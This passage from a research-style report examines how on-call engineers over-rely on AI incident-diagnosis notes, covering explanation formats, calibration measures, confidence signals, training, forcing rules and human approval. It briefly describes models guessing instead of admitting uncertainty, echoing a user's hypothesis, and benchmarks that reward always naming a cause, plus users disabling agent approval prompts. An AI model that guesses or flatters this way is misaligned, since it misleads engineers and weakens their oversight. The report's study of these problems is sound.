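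Showing arguments for and against a conclusion may also help. Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems that they mostly couldn't solve themselves. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also saw an argument for it, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. They also accepted more right answers when they saw both arguments (67.7%) than when they saw only the answer (60.4%), so they weren't just becoming more suspicious.

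But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each. So the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements in 100 and could easily be chance. When people said they already knew the solution, they did better with the answer alone (80% right) than with both sides (61.5%). Those groups were even smaller, but a weak counterargument might well lead an experienced engineer to abandon a correct diagnosis.

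### Why cheap checks matter

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could help people reject wrong answers if the explanations made checking much easier than doing the task alone. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

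The highlighted route made no difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") didn't help, because people had to trace every step themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the checking rule would predict.

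In one version, the route turned blue after it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version. A program that can detect the error could also withhold the answer, as Kiro's automated checks might do with bad arithmetic. Operators are more useful for catching errors that a program can't detect.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this idea to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets people verify the answer, which an accurate account of the AI's reasoning may not do. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that benefit. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the results were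 already known when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking.

Fok and Weld also describe a maze problem that is much closer to incident diagnosis. A maze has three exits, and the question is which one is nearest. The AI picks an exit and highlights a valid route to it, but that route doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to be of little use, and expect people to do better if they see the shortest route to each exit. They didn't test this. An engineer with a note about one cause has the same problem. Evidence that a release went out before the failure doesn't show whether the database or the network is a more likely cause, so the engineer needs similar evidence about those too.

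A newer study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the same kind of explanation can make checking easier in one task but not in another. People answered ten logic questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only its answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an explanation it had written. AI explanations didn't help with puzzles about visual patterns. In one experiment, 27 people solved these puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% when they saw an explanation, although they became more confident.

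A verbal argument is fairly easy to check against a verbal question, but checking a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle can take as much effort as solving the puzzle, because the reader has to match sentences to shapes. A note that describes a graph in words may be similarly hard to check, so it should include the graph.

This doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit on logic questions from the same test. One possible reason is that a researcher wrote their explanations for wrong answers to support those answers, while the AI's explanations in the newer study may have contained flaws that people could spot. The newer study also had only 20 people in each group. Even with the best format, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

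### A list of causes or a chain of reasoning

A ranked list of possible causes did badly in a radiology experiment, although it sounds like a good defence against fixing on one too early. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

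| Format | AI's first answer was right | Radiologists followed a wrong first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They were 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI, 9.7 ahead of those who saw the list, and 7.2 ahead of those who saw only the diagnosis.

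Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Some of the advantage probably came from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

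The result for the list is a useful warning, even though the AI made mistakes on different cases in each format. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete, so people stop thinking of others.

Pairs of explanations helped the developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study, and each explanation came with instructions for testing it. The radiologists' list had no such instructions. A short list of possible causes, with a test for each, therefore seems better for an investigation note than a long ranking.

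### Evidence that operators don't read

Operators can use evidence to catch an error only if they look at it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't use them. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People also spent roughly two minutes on a question when they clicked, compared with one when they didn't.

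Doubt doesn't always lead to checking either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI's text less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited it in much the same way. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated display made this difficult. An on-call engineer would have even less time. Extra detail can also fail for other reasons, as it did for the nurses who followed misleading predictions even when the relevant data was highlighted.

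In Salter's article, Beth Adele Long says an AI's "wall of text" is harder to evaluate than a colleague's short assertion because engineers already know how to judge their colleagues. They give more weight to someone who has worked on the system for five years than to a new hire, and less to a person who is "often wrong, never in doubt", which is how Long describes most AI. A shorter note from the AI would be easier to judge, but still not as easy as a colleague's remark, because engineers don't have the same history with the AI.

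The checking rule gives a rough test of whether extra text is worth the time it takes to read. If a note is 80% likely to be right and a mistake would waste an hour, the average loss from acting on it unchecked is 12 minutes. Each extra minute of reading is then worthwhile only if it raises the share of errors the operator catches by at least eight percentage points. If the note is only 40% likely to be right, three points are enough. A link to the crucial measurement could easily do that, but a paragraph that repeats the alert wouldn't.

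The engineers at Westermo complained that the root cause section sometimes repeated error messages from the evidence section. They found the evidence among the most useful parts, because it directed them to relevant logs before they had accepted or rejected the cause. They suggested hiding the agent's reasoning steps, assumptions and limitations at first. Hiding the reasoning steps seems sensible, but a hurried reader may never open the limitations. It would be better to keep the limitation most likely to change the conclusion in the main note and put the rest behind a link.

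### A capacity note, rewritten

The following note is invented. An online shop's search page has become slow, and the agent posts this:

> Search is slow because of a capacity shortage. Traffic has doubled and the servers are overloaded. The scaling guide recommends adding servers in this situation. Add 20 servers now.

The note is short and clear, but an engineer can't tell which parts the agent measured. "Traffic has doubled" sounds like twice as many customers, when the agent has only counted requests arriving at the search program. Other programs may be sending the same requests again because the first attempts timed out. This invented version makes the difference visible:

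> At 02:10, requests to search rose from 9,000 to 18,000 a minute (query A), and processor use rose from 55% to 96% (query B). The likely cause, not yet confirmed, is that more customers are searching than the servers can handle. The measurements would look the same if something else had slowed search and other programs were resending requests that timed out. Query C can help distinguish the two causes because it counts each customer's search once, however often other programs resend it. An operator would need to run it on the website's entry logs, which the agent can't read. If the count has doubled, the first cause is more likely. If it is flat, it would be better to find out what slowed search before adding servers. The agent used the scaling guide, which was last edited in March 2023, before automatic resending began in May 2025.

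Queries A and B let the engineer confirm the measurements, but only query C helps choose between the causes. If the agent can read the entry logs, it should run query C itself and report the result. The dates show that the guide couldn't have covered automatic resending, but a guide's date alone doesn't show whether it is correct.

The new note could still mislead the engineer. If customer searches had risen by 20%, that might have been enough to slow the servers and start the resending, in which case both explanations would be partly right. If someone was flooding the shop with automated searches, query C would count each one as a new search, and the result would point to a capacity shortage. The note doesn't mention that possibility, so the engineer would have to think of it.

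The rewritten note is also about four times as long. Suppose reading the extra text and running query C takes three minutes and catches 90% of wrong diagnoses, and adding servers because of a wrong diagnosis wastes half an hour. The longer note then saves time on average if the agent's capacity diagnoses are right less than about 89% of the time. If adding servers is cheap and easy to undo, the engineer could add them first and run query C while they start.

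## Stating how sure the agent is

The rewritten capacity note describes the cause as "likely", which one engineer might read as 60% and another as 95%. Those readings could lead to different decisions, because in that example running query C saves time only if the diagnosis is less than about 89% likely to be right. A percentage would help, but only if the agent's diagnoses have been right about as often as its percentages imply.

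### Measuring calibration

A team can check an agent's stated confidence by collecting notes with known outcomes, grouping them by confidence, and comparing each group's confidence with the share that were right. Suppose an agent marked ten notes as 90% certain and six were right, a gap of 30 percentage points. An agent that was really right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one in 80 such groups, so 90% is almost certainly too high. But ten notes are too few to estimate the true figure precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

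The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

*n*ₖ is the number of notes in group *k*, and *N* is the total number. Suppose the same agent also marked 40 notes as 50% certain and 22 of them (55%) were right. The gap for that group is five points, so the agent's ECE is (10/50 × 30) + (40/50 × 5), or ten points.

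An agent can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still mislead people about rare incidents. Suppose it marks each of its 100 notes as 90% certain. It is right about 88 of 95 routine incidents and two of five unusual ones, or 90 of 100 overall, so its ECE is zero. But an engineer with an unusual incident sees 90% when the real chance is 40%. And because every note has the same figure, nobody can use it to decide which notes to check.

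A second agent might give exactly the same diagnoses but mark the routine ones as 93% certain and the unusual ones as 40%. Its ECE would also be close to zero, but its figures would be far more useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two agents. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first agent scores 0.090 and the second 0.077. The scores are close because so few of the incidents are unusual, so a team should also measure calibration for unusual incidents separately. If 5% of incidents were unusual, this would take time, because an agent with Kiro's workload of 250 investigations a month would produce only about 12 notes on them a month.

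### Four ways to get a figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent how sure it is. But the model generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of the note, and the figure need not match how often the agent has been right. It can also change from run to run, as it did in ARGUS.

A team can instead repeat the investigation and count how often the agent names the same cause. If the agent blames the database in seven of ten runs, the agreement is 70%. Repetition would expose a cause that the agent had picked more or less at random, but not a mistake that it makes every time. For example, Claude's repeated misdiagnosis of the broken cache would have had 100% agreement.

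Asking several models helps with mistakes that only one of them makes. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Agreement between models can therefore also overstate how likely a cause is to be right.

The fourth way is to compare the proposed cause with similar past incidents whose causes engineers have established. This method requires a long and accurate record of incidents, and it helps little when a system fails in a new way.

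A team can correct the figures from any of these methods using its own results. If notes marked 90% have been right 60% of the time, the software can display 60% instead. That makes the figure accurate on average, but it doesn't help anyone tell which notes in that group are right.

### Scoring a cause against past incidents

An early method built for cloud incidents combines past records with repeated questioning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, designed it to work with any diagnostic agent, since it needs only the description of the incident and the cause that the agent proposed. It has four steps:

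1. A search program looks through 98,308 past incidents for ones with similar descriptions. It retrieves about 15 on average, along with their established causes.
2. GPT-4 reads these and the new incident, but not the proposed cause. It writes several short analyses of whether the past incidents provide enough evidence to work out the new cause, then answers yes or no several times. The share of yes answers is the first score.
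3. GPT-4 reads the proposed cause and rates it repeatedly. It considers whether the cause contains false information, whether the past incidents support it, and whether it is detailed enough to help an engineer. The average rating is the second score.
4. A program converts the two scores into a confidence figure, using the thresholds that gave the lowest ECE on 2,000 other incidents.

The second step is useful even though it ignores the cause that the method is supposed to judge, because GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too highly and right ones too low when the past incidents offered little evidence. In a test on 3,000 incidents, where GPT-4 had also proposed the causes, the full method had an ECE of 8.2 points, compared with 15.7 without the first score and 11.8 without the fitted thresholds. The full method did about as well or better on causes proposed by weaker models, with an ECE of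 5.3 to 8.4 points.

These are good results, but a program that marked every one of GPT-4's proposed causes as 43% certain would have had an even lower ECE, close to zero, because 43.4% of them were right. Better evidence for PACE-LM than its low ECE comes from the causes to which it gave a confidence of 80% to 100%. Human graders judged 86% of these to be clearly or very similar to the cause that engineers had established. An engineer who saw a confidence that high would have had good reason to trust the cause about twice as much as an average one.

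The ECE figures also depend on GPT-4's marking. Because human marking was expensive, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each proposed cause with the established one, and set the pass mark so that the results agreed with human graders' on a separate sample. GPT-4 proposed the causes, rated them and marked them, so it could have made the same mistake at all three stages.

PACE-LM probably works best on recurring failures. In the paper's example of a high-confidence diagnosis, machines with a certain type of processor sometimes stopped responding after a restart or a bad update. The proposed cause matched the engineers' explanation almost word for word. A new failure that looks like an old one would be more dangerous, because GPT-4 could treat the resemblance as evidence for the familiar cause.

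Some newer systems, including ARGUS and Atlassian's, calculate confidence from the evidence instead of from past accuracy. They could add a version of PACE-LM's last step. For example, if only half of Atlassian's hypotheses that scored around 0.87 had been right, the note could include that figure.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether a model guesses or admits it when it doesn't know an answer, using factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which includes those it answered partially or not at all.

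Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, as does Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts Carbon at 11%, apparently at its high setting, so the model may guess more at higher effort.

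A rate of 59% means that a model guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest percentage of correct answers, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of all the questions wrong, so it guesses on more than half of the 21% it can't answer. A model that knows very little can have a low rate if it usually declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

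Companies may also use the same term for different measures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a rate of 4.2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The two figures for Astra are too far apart to be the same measure, so a team comparing models needs to know what each percentage is a percentage of.

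All these rates are for factual questions, not incidents. An agent that can search logs may need to guess less often, but it may also face more questions that the available evidence can't settle. As a rough comparison, the models that Tran and colleagues tested on incident summaries would have a rate of 94% by the AA-Omniscience definition. Current agents that can search logs may do much better, but the result shows that models can guess about incidents as readily as about facts.

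### A trial of confidence signals

Good confidence figures help only if people use them well. The phishing analysts in Bono's trial knew how often the agent was right when it judged a message safe, but they couldn't tell from that overall rate which of those judgments were wrong.

The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) therefore combined an average with a signal for each case. Its 72 physicians, all trained to use language models, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the registered plan, each physician had about 75 minutes and saw the cases in random order. Everyone saw the same prepared recommendations, so skill at writing prompts couldn't affect the results.

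The researchers randomly chose who would see only the recommendations and who would also see two cues:

- **Average accuracy:** a line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.
- **Confidence in this case:** a percentage and a traffic light showed how confident three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were, on average, that the recommendation was right.

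The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange if it was higher but still below 100%. It was green only if all three models were 100% confident, and even then a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. That would be a large benefit from a small change to the screen, although the interval is also consistent with a very small benefit.

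Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The accuracy line may not have contributed much, since half the recommendations contained serious errors and any figure above 50% would have made them look better than they were. The traffic light may have identified the bad recommendations, or it may just have made physicians more careful. General caution helps when half the advice is wrong, but it would help much less with an agent that was right 95% of the time, because most of the extra checking would be spent on correct advice.

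The signal may also have been more accurate in the trial than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may find such errors easier to spot than ones a model makes naturally. When ChatGPT makes a natural mistake, the models rating it may well make the same mistake and score the recommendation highly.

### When the signal is wrong

A green confidence light on a wrong note can be worse than no light, because it removes the operator's reason to check. If the note is correct, a red light usually just prompts an unnecessary check, though it could also lead the operator to abandon the correct diagnosis.

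The overall effect depends on how many of the wrong notes the signal flags. Suppose 20 of 100 notes are wrong, a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each wrong note that gets through wastes an hour. A team could check every note or only the 40 without a green light.

| What the team checks | Wrong notes that get through | Time spent checking | Total time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
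| All 100 notes | 4 | 500 minutes | 740 minutes |
| 40 flagged notes, including 18 of the wrong ones | 5.6 | 200 minutes | 536 minutes |
| 40 flagged notes, including 8 of the wrong ones | 13.6 | 200 minutes | 1,016 minutes |

In the last row, the lights are no better than chance, and the team would have done better to ignore them. Relying on the lights saves time only if they flag at least 14 of the 20 wrong notes. An engineer who never checks a green note may not find out that the lights have stopped working, particularly if the notes are all-clears. The team could find out by regularly checking a random sample of green notes.

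### Letting an agent say "cause not established"

When an agent names a cause with low confidence, the name may influence the reader more than the confidence figure does. An engineer who reads "database fault, 30%" may start looking for database faults, even though the agent thinks the cause is probably something else. The note "cause not established" doesn't steer the engineer toward any particular cause.

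Whether the agent should name a cause depends on how much time a right answer saves and a wrong one wastes. If the engineer will act on the note without checking it, naming the cause saves time on average when

*p* > *w* / (*s* + *w*)

where *p* is the chance that the cause is right, *s* is the time saved if it is right, and *w* is the time wasted if it is wrong. If both are 20 minutes, the agent should name any cause that is more than 50% likely. If a wrong cause wastes an hour, the threshold rises to 75%. An engineer who will check first can make use of less certain suggestions.

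AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. OpenRCA and ITBench-AA give zero both for naming a wrong cause and for admitting that the cause is unknown. An agent built to score well on them should always name a cause, however unlikely, and that habit would be harmful in real incidents.

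Language models may also commit to an answer too early. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a study by Succi and colleagues, who found that clinicians keep several diagnoses open and refine them as information arrives, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers." Models designed for reasoning did only slightly better. An incident agent with the same tendency would need an explicit instruction or a separate check to make it leave a cause open.

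An agent that stays silent when it is unsure also withholds some correct causes, as the PACE-LM results can illustrate. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed causes had a confidence of 80% or more. About 17 of those would be right, as would about 26 of the other 80. If the agent named only the top 20, it would spare engineers about 54 wrong causes but withhold about 26 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong cause wastes more than about half as much time as a right one saves.

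The agent could still report those 80 causes as possibilities. It could write "cause not established" at the top of the note, then list what it measured, what it ruled out, and one or two possible causes with a test for each. An engineer could use such a note to decide where to look first, but would be less likely to treat it as a reason to roll back a release. The team would need to track how often the agent writes "cause not established" as well as how accurate it is when it names a cause, because an agent could be very accurate by naming a cause only in the easiest incidents.

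In security work, an alert that the agent can't explain has to stay open. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, nearly one in five of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records were real attacks. Analysts would have received those alerts if the agents had passed them on as "not established". Where attacks are rarer, analysts would have to read many more harmless alerts for each attack they caught. The agent could reduce that work by searching again under a different name or time range before giving up.

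## Training reviewers and setting rules for acting on a note

Even a note with good evidence and a realistic confidence figure may reach someone who is tired, hurried or new to the system. A team can train people to expect wrong notes and set rules for what they do before acting on any note. In one small experiment, people who had seen an automated aid fail during training were much better at catching the same kind of failure later, but no better at catching another kind. Rules that require checks or approvals can also help, although people stop paying attention when they have too much to approve.

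Training can take four forms:

| Training | What an on-call engineer would do |
| --- | --- |
| General instruction | Attend a talk on how language models make mistakes |
| Practice with the agent's errors | Work through past incidents in which some of the agent's notes are wrong |
| Feedback on one's own decisions | Review the notes they accepted or rejected, next to the cause the team later established |
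| Drills without the agent | Diagnose a simulated outage with the agent switched off |

### Warnings and courses

General instruction is the cheapest of the four, but it doesn't seem to protect people well from wrong recommendations. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong recommendations still misled them.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested short warnings in three experiments. People sorted pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI labelled each of the first 60 pictures and got ten wrong, always the ones with 40% dark and 60% light cells. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. By the second half of the AI-assisted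 task, students who had read the 20% error figure made fewer mistakes on those ten pictures than students who got no figure.

Vicente and Matute advise telling people the AI's error rate rather than only its accuracy, but the group told the error rate did not differ significantly from the group told the accuracy. A more general warning also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than people who had the AI and a warning.

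The students with no figure later guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%, but many had still followed it on the one type of picture it always got wrong. A warning about that type of picture would probably have helped them more than knowing the overall error rate. For an on-call engineer, "Claude tends to mistake a broken cache for a shortage of servers" is more useful than "Claude can make mistakes".

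Courses can change how people work with AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop were about 16 percentage points less likely than a control group to accept the prompts suggested to them. When they accepted a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. These habits are useful to an engineer investigating an incident with an agent, but an engineer who receives a finished note at 3 a.m. may not ask any follow-up questions.

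### Practice with an aid that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with direct experience of failure. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, though one was later excluded for not following the instructions. When something broke, a program raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair, much as an investigation note does. The students could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

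All the students learned that the program could fail. In training, half saw it handle ten faults perfectly, while the other half saw it miss two of the ten. Everyone then worked with it for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The program missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed faults in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
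| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first missed fault. After that, they did almost as well as the others, so one real failure may have prepared them in a way the warning hadn't. Training is useful because it lets people experience their first failure where it does no harm.

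But missed faults in training didn't make the students more sceptical of the program's diagnoses. In a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check the system any more often when the program reported no fault. An engineer who has practised only with wrong causes may still trust a false all-clear, so a team's exercises should include both wrong causes and missed faults.

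Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis hadn't opened all the readings they needed to test it. But one in five (about three people) had opened them all and followed the diagnosis anyway. Exercises should therefore also cover what a reading would look like if the note were wrong.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices have it. The spacecraft experiment fits this conclusion, since training greatly reduced one kind of error without eliminating it and didn't change the other. The experiment had only 23 students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Nobody appears to have repeated it with engineers and AI investigation notes.

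### Feedback and drills

There is less evidence about feedback on people's own decisions, because experiments often leave it out or combine it with something else. Bahner and colleagues, for example, told students after each 20-minute training unit how well they had detected faults. That feedback may account for part of the benefit of seeing the program fail.

People seem to need feedback to tell when an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on the limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by it than the remaining students did, so they knew that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was a mistake. The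 study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lecture helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a discussion led by a teacher, who could tell students which changes were wrong.

All-clears rarely produce feedback by themselves, so the team would have to recheck a sample of closed alerts and tell the analyst what it found.

Drills without the agent are meant to keep engineers able to diagnose faults themselves. Kalache describes simulations that Rootly built with the training company Uptime Labs. An engineer takes charge of a simulated outage at an online shop and investigates it with monitoring tools, while language models play colleagues who want updates. Kalache says the simulation feels real, but gives no figures on whether engineers who have done it handle real outages better.

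Kalache's comparison with aviation is more persuasive. A modern turbine engine shuts down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a shutdown outside a simulator. American airline captains must still have training or a proficiency check every six months. Kalache also cites TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misdiagnosed a problem with one engine and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do, but Kalache doesn't say how much simulator practice the crew had had, so it isn't evidence that drills work.

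### Forming a view before reading the note

A team can ask engineers to write down a suspected cause before they open the agent's note. Psychologists call this kind of rule a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about a decision before they can accept an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such rules with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

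| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't remove it, since people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people under the forcing rules must have done about five percentage points worse when it was right. That makes forcing a poor choice if the AI is usually right and its mistakes do little harm. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have raised their overall accuracy from about 34% to 43%.

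People also disliked the designs that protected them best. They rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, though not as more mentally demanding. They also tended to do worse on wrong suggestions when they trusted the system and wanted to keep using it. A team that picks the rules its engineers prefer might therefore choose badly. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than a short delay.

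Asking reviewers about the note's assumptions may also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people thought it more helpful, and asking both questions didn't seem to help further. A reviewer of the earlier capacity note could be asked, "What does this diagnosis take for granted?" One answer is that every request came from a new customer search.

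These rules don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements about violence. The forcing was particularly ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The order may also matter less for average accuracy than for catching errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors also did better with AI, whether they made a diagnosis before seeing its output or used it throughout.

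On-call engineers needn't spend extra time to form their own view before reading the agent's note. Kiro's agent takes a median of 13.6 minutes to post its diagnosis, so an engineer who is already awake can look at the graphs and write down a suspected cause while waiting. If the note is already there, taking a minute to form a hypothesis is probably worthwhile when the next step is a rollback, but not when it is opening a log.

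The engineer should keep that hypothesis from the agent until the note is finished. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants' mistakes carried over into the AI's advice and made both the advice and the final rankings worse. Training in prompt writing reduced this carryover but didn't stop it. An engineer who tells the agent "I think it's the database" may get back the same guess with a convincing explanation.

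### A second person's approval

A team can require a second person to approve changes that are hard to undo. The benefit depends on how independently that person judges the change. If an engineer misses half of all wrong notes, and a colleague working separately also misses half, only a quarter get through. If the colleague reads the same note and is misled in the same way, close to half still get through. The review of automation research found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a person isn't enough.

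The second person should therefore see the proposed change and the measurements before the agent's explanation. They also need to know what the change would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, suggests showing whether an action can be undone.

A more experienced approver should catch more errors but will still miss many. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors made the wrong choice 66% of the time when an AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for people without that training. This limits what a company can expect from a senior sign-off rule, such as the disputed one at Amazon.

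An AI could be the second reviewer, but the models in *Trusting the Tool* accepted false assurances too. An AI reviewer would therefore need to check each claim separately against the original evidence.

Google requires an engineer's approval only for riskier fixes. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes an agent that can fix minor incidents alone but needs an engineer to accept its proposals for critical operations. A separate control program tries out each change without applying it, and sends the decision to an engineer if the risk looks high. Engineers have fewer decisions to make and get a prediction of what each change will do, but this relies on the program correctly identifying risky changes.

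### When approval becomes a habit

Approval protects a system only while the reviewer is paying attention. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and ready to approve the next one too. Sending more actions for approval can therefore make a system less safe.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a week, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all 200 might be so rushed that they catch only two of the ten. Now suppose the team sends the reviewer only the 40 riskiest changes, which include eight of the harmful ones. If the reviewer has time to catch 70% of those eight, they stop five or six. With these invented figures, reviewing the shorter list is safer than reviewing everything as long as it contains at least three of the harmful changes.

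*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows that people switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. Of 290 user reports about agents that work with files, 105 involved a problem with human review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because asking could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do. The reports can't show how common these problems are among all users.

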